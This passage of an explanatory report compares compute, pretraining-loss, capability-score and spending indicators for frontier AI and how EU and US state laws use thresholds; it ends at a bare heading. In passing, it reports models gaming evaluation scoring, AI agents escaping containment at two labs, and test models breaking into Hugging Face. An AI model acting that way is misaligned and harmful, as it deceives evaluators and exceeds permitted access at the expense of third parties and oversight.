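# Choosing Among Conflicting Measures of AI Compute, Capability and Spending

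## What do the indicators measure, and why do regulators use more than one?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Governments, outside evaluators and developers all want to know how capable and how risky each one is. Nobody can measure risk directly, so they rely on indicators, which are measurable signs of capability or risk. A rule often starts to apply when an indicator reaches a particular value, called a threshold. Common indicators come from different points in a model's life, and they often disagree.

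### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the resulting model as a compressor, because predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. He says new and hard-to-predict abilities arise in pretraining, and the later stages mostly draw them out.

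The main later stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. By late 2025, developers were using RL to improve the reasoning of every major general-purpose model, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

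Using a trained model also takes computation. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and every token in the chain requires additional operations. The same model can do better on a hard problem when it is allowed to generate more tokens.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a total rather than a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand such chips would need roughly a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the thresholds governments have chosen.

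Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, using the model's structure and the amount of training data. They plan large runs closely because each one ties up tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the total without seeing the model's design or data, and few other indicators allow this kind of outside check.

What counts as training compute is somewhat ambiguous. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) used so little compute, usually around 1% of the pretraining amount and about 14% in the most extreme large case they knew of. That argument looks weaker now that reinforcement learning is standard. Bengio and colleagues point out that the improvements of 2025 came largely without larger training runs.

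The more basic problem is that compute is only indirectly related to harm. It correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with risk, and each correlation is loose. Abilities sometimes jump while prediction improves only gradually. The harm an ability causes depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds, but even they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

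### Pretraining loss

The next indicator in the chain is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text that the developer kept out of training, so lower is better. On OpenAI's test set, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models have gone below 0.8. Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, even though the differences between these values look small. He adds that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

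A developer can watch the loss fall during pretraining and use it to forecast how strong the model will be when that stage ends. Outsiders rarely see these figures, which labs have treated as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. But Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's on December 4.

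Even published figures are hard to compare. OpenAI measures loss on a snapshot of its own code, while another lab will use different text and may split it into tokens differently. Microsoft could directly compare its MAI-2 Base model, which had a loss of 0.819, only because OpenAI let it use the same test set and both companies split text into tokens the same way. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Microsoft's statement, which adds that other labs would need a different unit and different test data.

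Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. A developer can greatly improve a model's abilities with months of RL, and its pretraining loss will stay the same.

### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, in general or in one dangerous field. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score. Benchmarks quickly become less useful as models improve. MMLU is a multiple-choice test from 2020 on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

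The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get around this. The research group Epoch AI computes it from about 40 benchmarks of varying difficulty, so a model too good for the old tests still gets a meaningful score from the new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) likens the result to a chess rating. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* cautions that a highly specialised model can get a low score and still be very capable in its own field. This matters if the field is dangerous. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI, which includes many of its own benchmarks. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores, because the internal and public data overlap too little (the reference page *Epoch AI* explains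 the difference).

The evaluation group METR uses a more intuitive unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, let models attempt the same tasks, fitted a curve of the models' success rate against the human times, and read off where the curve crossed 50%. The tasks included:

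- picking the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds)
- fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes)
- speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips (8 hours)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was measured at around 50 minutes in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

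An eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about eight hours. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish such tasks much faster. A horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't carry over to others. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The same note reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a wide 95% confidence interval, from under 2 hours to over 20.

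Tests for dangerous fields are different. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, an evaluator might ask novices to simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. This kind of test is much closer to the harm regulators care about than a FLOP count is, although it is still a simulation.

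All of these tests need a working model and someone with access to it, which for an unreleased model means the developer and anyone the developer lets in. They also need elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators choose and adjust the model's tools on a small set of practice tasks, run the main set six times, check whether the model had enough tokens, and review the runs for cases where it gamed the scoring. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes the result only once the model is public.

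### The developer's money and size

Some indicators describe the company more than the model, such as the cost of a training run, yearly research spending, revenue and the number of users. Cost follows compute closely. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. These figures cover chip rental for the final pretraining run, but not staff or earlier experiments. The number of operations that a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling every 2.1 years, however, so initially equivalent thresholds in dollars and FLOP will diverge.

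The company's accountants hold these figures. A research budget exists before training starts, while revenue and user numbers for a model arrive only after release. What outsiders see depends a good deal on whether the company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and began trading on November 19. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The same commentator complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it starts a training run. So a listed company's financial figures may be easier to trust than its technical ones, but they are less informative. Revenue gives a regulator some idea of who can afford to comply with a rule, and user numbers show how many people a failure might reach, but neither shows whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon.

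The early and easily counted numbers are on the whole the ones furthest from harm:

| Indicator | Unit | Who holds the number | When it is known | Why it cannot serve alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP | Developer; chip provider can check | Before training | Easy to count, but distant from harm |
| Pretraining loss | Average prediction error | Developer | During pretraining | Blind to RL; hard to compare across labs |
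| Capability evaluations | Test score, ECI points, hours | Developer and anyone with access to the model | Mostly after training | Closest to harm, but slow and imprecise |
| Money and size | Dollars, users | Developer; investors too if listed | Budget before training, revenue and users after release | Describes the company, not the model |

### Selecting, judging and capping

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the indicator is for. Regulators and companies want to use indicators to select whom to examine, judge how risky a model is, and cap development.

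Regulators need a first filter, a threshold that is easy to check, to decide which models or developers get a closer look. Heim and Koessler compare it to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant has crossed some level, and does a thorough assessment only if it has. The filter can be crude as long as crossing it brings only modest duties, such as notifying the government and running tests. It also has to identify models early, because a regulator may want precautions in place during training, such as strong security against theft of the model.

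Judging a model's risk is more demanding, because the result may decide whether the developer can release it and with what safeguards. Heim and Koessler would use capability evaluations here, on the principle that the more burdensome and definitive a requirement is, the more closely its indicator should track risk. Some developers already use evaluations this way. In their published safety frameworks, they name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. The frameworks then connect test results to decisions about development and release, as the Frontier Model Forum describes.

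A cap sets a value that developers may not pass until they meet stated conditions. Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements, which would hold until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting compute instead, counting all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities rather than the size of one training run. Much of their effort goes into a definition that companies could not escape by adjusting or relabelling their work. It seems right to judge any cap by how well it resists such evasion, because developers have far more reason to make the number come out low when reaching a limit means they have to stop than when tripping a first filter means some tests and paperwork.

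No single indicator is well suited to all three jobs, so a regulator will usually have several readings of the same model, and they may disagree. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. A regulator who went by loss would have treated o3 as nothing new. If o3 had been dangerous, that would have been a miss, which is a failure to act against a dangerous model. Acting on whichever reading looks most alarming risks a false alarm, which is action against a safe model.

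## How far have the indicators disagreed, and what pulls them apart?

### The recorded cases

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders could only guess how closely pretraining losses and test scores moved together. Kaplan's post of December 4 put them side by side. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the post, gives the values behind the charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
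|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses can be compared only between models from the same company. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose 10.5 points while the loss stayed the same to three decimal places. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002.

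Dividing each gap by its measure's yearly rate of improvement converts it into time. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that pace, o3's 0.002 advantage in loss is about a month of progress.

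GPT-4.5 is the more difficult case because it has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. A regulator could not fix this with a better conversion formula, because any formula that uses loss alone and always counts lower loss as stronger would rank GPT-4.5 above o1 and o3.

AECI is Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its scores are worth checking against Epoch AI's public index, which puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. The AECI score for o1 is almost identical, and the score for o3 is just above 148.5, the top of Epoch's 90% interval. The two scales aren't strictly interchangeable, but Anthropic's choice of benchmarks seems unlikely to have produced the pattern. The test settings are a bigger concern, because Anthropic ran the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public form. This probably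 favors Claude in comparisons between the companies, but it doesn't affect comparisons among OpenAI's own models.

Loss and capability scores agree more closely for the 2026 models. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, three successive Claude models, had losses of 0.250, 0.248 and 0.237 and scores of 169.9, 174.6 and 179.4. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November had a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. Lower loss went with a higher score across these four models, but the rate varied widely. Fable 5.1 gained about as many points over Fable 5 as Fable 5.2 gained over Fable 5.1, with roughly a fifth of the improvement in loss. The two measures can also still rank models differently. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

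Training compute and capability have also diverged. On the day of Kaplan's post, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, another Chinese report, adds that these include models that advanced the frontier. The count covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion.

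The word "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. Nesov, who estimates the compute of frontier models from outside, thinks they did. The statement therefore doesn't show that the strongest Claude models fall below that threshold, but it does establish that a model below it can push the frontier.

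Kaplan goes further and, by 机器之心's account, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if nothing restricted its internal research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Spending can therefore also diverge from training compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $70 million, and a company can spend many times that on research while keeping each run small.

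### Algorithmic efficiency

The FLOP counts are low partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. They change the model's structure, choose the training text more carefully or adjust how quickly the parameters change during the run. These reductions multiply, so if one change halves the compute needed and another cuts it by a third, the developer needs only a third of the original amount.

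Researchers capture this with the idea of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the FLOP count. Algorithmic efficiency is 1 in a chosen reference year, and a value of 3 means that each operation achieves what three did in that year. Suppose efficiency is 1 today and triples every year, and reaching a certain capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. After three years efficiency is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the same capability takes 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who still uses 10²⁶ FLOP then gets the equivalent of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at today's efficiency.

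As efficiency improves, models trained at a fixed FLOP threshold become more capable each year, and capabilities that once required crossing the threshold become available below it. Lowering the threshold helps for a while. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress.

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, which nobody knows well. Threefold a year is a commonly used estimate, but it covers only pretraining and rests mostly on models from before 2024. After three years, the capability in the example would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP if efficiency doubled each year, but only 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-sixteenth as much, if it grew fivefold each year.

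To estimate the rate, Epoch AI combines the trend in capability scores with data on how much compute went into each model, then works out statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. This depends on knowing the compute, which companies usually keep secret. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent Claude models, as McCandlish says, an analysis that uses those estimates credits too much of the progress to compute and too little to software.

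Efficiency also differs between companies. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. If he is right, the same number of FLOP produces a stronger model at Anthropic than elsewhere. Efficiency can also rise suddenly. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 raised it about threefold by themselves. On his figures, if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with the new methods could match it with 10²⁶. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, thinks AI systems could produce a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

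Effective compute is hard to use for regulatory thresholds because nobody can count it directly. To estimate how efficient a new training method is, researchers have to compare the loss or test scores of the models it produces with those of older models. Effective compute helps explain why FLOP counts and capability diverge, but it isn't an independent measurement that could resolve the disagreement.

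### Reinforcement learning

Better pretraining algorithms can't explain the differences between the three Sonnet models, because their pretraining losses are the same. Kaplan attributes the differences to reinforcement learning (RL), which doesn't change pretraining loss. In RL, the model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a programming job, and an automatic checker or another model scores the attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

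RL at first used little compute. A 2025 Epoch AI essay, written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, compared GPT-4o with o1-high, the setting of o1 that reasons longest. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The RL behind these gains probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and the essay argues that using the same amount for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. The comparison assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which is likely but unconfirmed.

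A case from the Chinese developer DeepSeek doesn't depend on that assumption. Its R1-Zero model scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of RL and 71% after 8,000 training steps. A regulator who counted all of the RL compute would have seen an increase of about 20% over the FLOP used to pretrain the base model.

These are early figures, and RL didn't stay small. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If RL starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings the two level. RL can't keep growing at that rate for long afterwards, because the company has a limited number of chips. Some of RL's effect on the gap between loss and capability may therefore have been a one-time jump. Counting RL compute in full will make the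 FLOP total a more accurate record of the developer's computation, but it won't make that total a reliable proxy for capability, since an operation of RL can add a very different amount of capability from an operation of pretraining.

The public index provides the closest thing to a current estimate of how much RL has added overall. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, but only 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The difference of 8 points a year roughly measures the combined contribution of RL and longer reasoning. It is probably inexact, because the developers of reasoning models were improving other things at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also links faster progress on three of four capability measures to reasoning models.

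The jump may have come at different times at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) looked at each company's scores separately and found that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. It suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale RL. Other observers credit the later speed-up to AI coding agents helping with the research. The table above casts some doubt on Anthropic's timing, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had already gained 7.6 points over its predecessor with no change in loss. But if the explanation is even partly right, the relation between loss and capability shifted at different times in different companies, so a regulator couldn't have calibrated it on one company and applied it to another.

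### Compute spent when the model is used

Longer chains of reasoning also raise scores, but they use more compute. Producing one token takes roughly two FLOP for each active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP on a 500-token answer and about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on a 100,000-token chain of reasoning, ignoring some extra compute for handling long texts. The chain uses 200 times as much compute and may solve a problem that the short answer gets wrong. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute as about five billion such chains.

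Neither early indicator reflects this. The operations happen after training, so they don't count toward the training total, and they don't change the loss. OpenAI lists this as one weakness of its own preferred metric, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that o3 did substantially better with tools than without them, with no additional training. It also cites Claude Code, which gives a Claude model access to files and programs so that it can work as a coding assistant. Unlike a FLOP count or a loss, which describes the model alone, a capability score depends on the model, its tools and its token budget. Two evaluators can therefore get quite different scores from the same model without either making a mistake, and a score reported without its token budget is hard to interpret.

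It is hard to say how much of recent progress comes from this source. The jump from GPT-4o to o1-high combined RL with longer reasoning, which are hard to separate because RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. The most recent attempt is a research note by Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR, dated December 5, 2026. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the note proposes that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark results while loss barely changes. If so, OpenAI's models have drawn on the two sources of improvement in different proportions over the years. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports, and Techkoll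 gives no figure for the size of the effect.

### Distillation

Developers also make small models strong through distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all the possible next tokens, whereas a model in ordinary pretraining learns only from the one token that came next. These probabilities provide much more information per example, so the student can learn more from each operation.

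Producing a student model takes compute to train the teacher, generate the teacher's outputs, and train the student. Epoch AI found that rules typically count only the last. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its outputs took another 10²⁵, and the student took 5 × 10²⁴. A regulator who counted only the student's training run would record less than 2% of the total. But adding the teacher's whole training run to every student isn't obviously better, because one teacher can train dozens of students, and many of them will be small, harmless models that would then count as using more compute than their teacher.

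The classic measurement comes from DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was small and had modest abilities, so it would be rash to apply that ratio to today's frontier models. Synthetic data, where the student learns from finished text that another model wrote, raises the same accounting problem on a different scale. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this text took about a quarter of the model's pretraining compute.

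ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. At 14 ECI points a year, that difference of roughly seven months equals about 8 points. Distillation accounts for only part of it. The article uses the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream, because Chinese companies also copy methods that others have proved, buy the same training environments at a lower price, and learn from published research and leaks.

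Distillation may also affect Anthropic's compute figures. Nesov speculates that Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.8 partly by continuing to train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger Mythos model. If so, and if Anthropic's figure for Opus leaves out the compute used for Mythos, some of what looks like algorithmic efficiency actually comes from that compute. This is a guess about one model, but it suggests that whenever a developer reports a surprisingly low figure, regulators could ask whether it includes the compute used for any larger model whose outputs were used in training.

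Each cause leaves its own pattern across the indicators:

| Source of the gain | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining algorithms | Less needed for the same result | Lower for the same compute | Higher for the same compute |
| Reinforcement learning | Up by a tenth to a fifth in early cases, more since | No change | Higher |
| More tokens or tools in use | No change | No change | Higher, if the test allows them |
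| Distillation during pretraining | Often only the student's share | Lower for the same compute | Higher for the same compute |

Better algorithms and distillation make compute diverge from loss and capability scores, so a regulator who sees an unexpectedly low loss for a small FLOP count should ask about data, methods and teacher models. If a capability score is high but the loss is unremarkable, the regulator should ask about RL and token budgets, because RL and longer reasoning make those two indicators diverge.

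### What a disagreement should tell a regulator

The right response for a regulator depends on what caused the disagreement, and also on whether both readings are correct, whether someone has made an error, and whether one reading is early.

Often two indicators disagree because they measure different things, and both are correct. GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's test text better than o3, while o3 was better at the benchmark tasks. Averaging the two rankings would hide this difference. The regulator should use the indicator closest to the decision it has to make. To judge whether people can misuse the model today, for example, it should use tests of the finished system.

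In these cases the reassuring reading deserves less trust than the worrying one. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A very good loss is a reason to expect a strong model, but a mediocre loss doesn't rule one out, because RL may have added a great deal afterwards. A modest FLOP count doesn't rule one out either.

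At other times, indicators disagree because someone has measured one of them badly. Nesov had estimated, partly from prices and assumed profit margins, that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After McCandlish's statement, he cut the estimate substantially and revised several assumptions, including how efficiently the company uses its chips and which number format it trains in. Chips can do arithmetic in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and the 8-bit operations are usually twice as fast, but readers can't tell from a FLOP total alone which kind the developer counted.

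Loss has similar problems. Mowshowitz raises a concern about OpenAI's published curve, which runs from GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, some of the apparent lack of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could be an artefact of the new tokenizer. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 should be unaffected, since the change came before all of them. Capability tests can go wrong too, for instance through weak elicitation.

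A regulator that suspects an error should measure again before acting. It can get the developer's own records instead of an outside estimate, ask how the developer counted, and repeat the measurement on different data. These checks should shrink a mistake, but a real difference between indicators will remain.

One indicator may also lead the other in time. OpenAI says that GPT-4 could already make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, and that this led it to develop the ability deliberately and build its reasoning models. The first came out a year and a half after GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes that the loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. Evidently a base model of a given quality could support far more capability than its first release showed.

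A regulator who believes that one indicator is leading should treat it as a forecast. The low test score is accurate today but will probably go out of date, so it is useful to set a date for retesting and prepare safeguards in the meantime. Anyone who tests only public models will see progress even later, because of the delay before release. Anthropic's November internal model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best public model, which is about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

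It isn't always clear whether two indicators measure different things or one just shows the same thing earlier. If RL mostly draws out what pretraining created, as Pachocki believes, much of what o3 could do was already latent in a model like GPT-4o, and its loss was an early sign of those abilities. Kaplan puts more weight on what RL adds. The cases in the table fit both accounts. Under either one, it makes sense for a regulator to test again after every substantial round of RL, even if the base model hasn't changed.

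The largest disagreement of 2026 is still unresolved, and it could be of any of these kinds. Since early that year OpenAI's loss on its test text has fallen about seven times faster than before, by Cotra and Denain's estimate, or between four and ten times faster depending on how the trend is fitted. Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching speed-up. If the METR researchers' idea about output tokens is right, the indicators measure different things. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI concedes that its set of test text is small. Techkoll reports that METR sees a similar but less distinct speed-up in Anthropic's loss, which is some evidence against a fault specific to OpenAI's test set. The capability gains may also come later, once developers have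 applied RL to the better base models.

Each explanation has its own test. OpenAI could publish losses for the same models on a second, larger body of text, in a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If the bend disappeared, Ord would be right. Evaluators could rerun old and new models with the same fixed number of output tokens. If capability then speeds up in step with loss, differences in how models use long chains had been hiding the connection. Checking for a delay takes longest, because it requires scoring the same base models again after several more months of RL. Until then, a regulator can't safely treat the steady capability scores as proof that the fall in loss is harmless.

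## What do existing rules do when the indicators disagree?

Every major law on frontier AI starts from a FLOP count, and none mentions pretraining loss. In the European Union, both developers and officials can argue that the count puts a model in the wrong category. The American state laws add a test of the developer's revenue but otherwise treat the count as final.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is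 evidence of it. The Act presumes a model passes if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the training compute threshold. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting, because later training can push the total over it.

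The developer, which bears the burden of proof, can send arguments against the presumption with its notice. Under the guidelines, these arguments should include measured or forecast benchmark results, and preferably details such as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept good safeguards as an argument because, in its view, a model that has them still presents the risk, and safeguards are how the developer meets its duties.

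The duties still apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, which would presumably include a round of reinforcement learning that made a weak model strong.

Designation deals with the opposite error, a dangerous model below the line. Under *Article 52*, the Commission can place a model in the class on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include:

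- the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy use
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- the number of business users and end users

This list includes most of the indicators compared so far. The Act gives no weights for them, so it has no rule for a model with few parameters, excellent test scores and hardly any users. Only reach has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

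Article 51, read literally, already covers a highly capable model below 10²⁵ FLOP without a decision from anyone. But in practice, the European Commission tells developers below that threshold that they needn't notify it or follow the safety rules unless it designates their model, so someone in Brussels has to notice the model first. The members of the scientific panel, who can alert the Commission to such models, took up their posts only in June 2026, and much of their work since October has concerned AI agents that escaped containment at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's account of their November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions no designation.

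The Act is also weak on timing, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research or development before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the incidents of summer 2026 fell into this gap, since the OpenAI models that broke into the company Hugging Face were still in testing. The Commission reads the Act somewhat more broadly, treating internal use as a market release if that use is essential to a service sold in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

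### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classifies developers first by training compute and then by revenue. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and make no false statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". It must then also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

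The revenue test sorts developers by what they can afford and does not correct a misleading FLOP count. It can also classify developers oddly. Because the test counts all revenue, a phone company with a small AI laboratory becomes "large" as soon as the laboratory trains one model above the FLOP threshold. A start-up whose sales rise sharply in spring stays "small" until the following January.

SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal or designation, so a developer can't get an exemption by showing that its model is weak, and officials can't add a strong model that used less compute. This gives developers certainty, but it already has a drawback. SB 53 requires no release report for the 2026 Claude models that, by Sam McCandlish's account, advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, no matter how much money Anthropic has.

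New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different test, based on the amount and cost of compute. Unusually, that version also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended law follows California's approach, with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

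### Executive Order 14110

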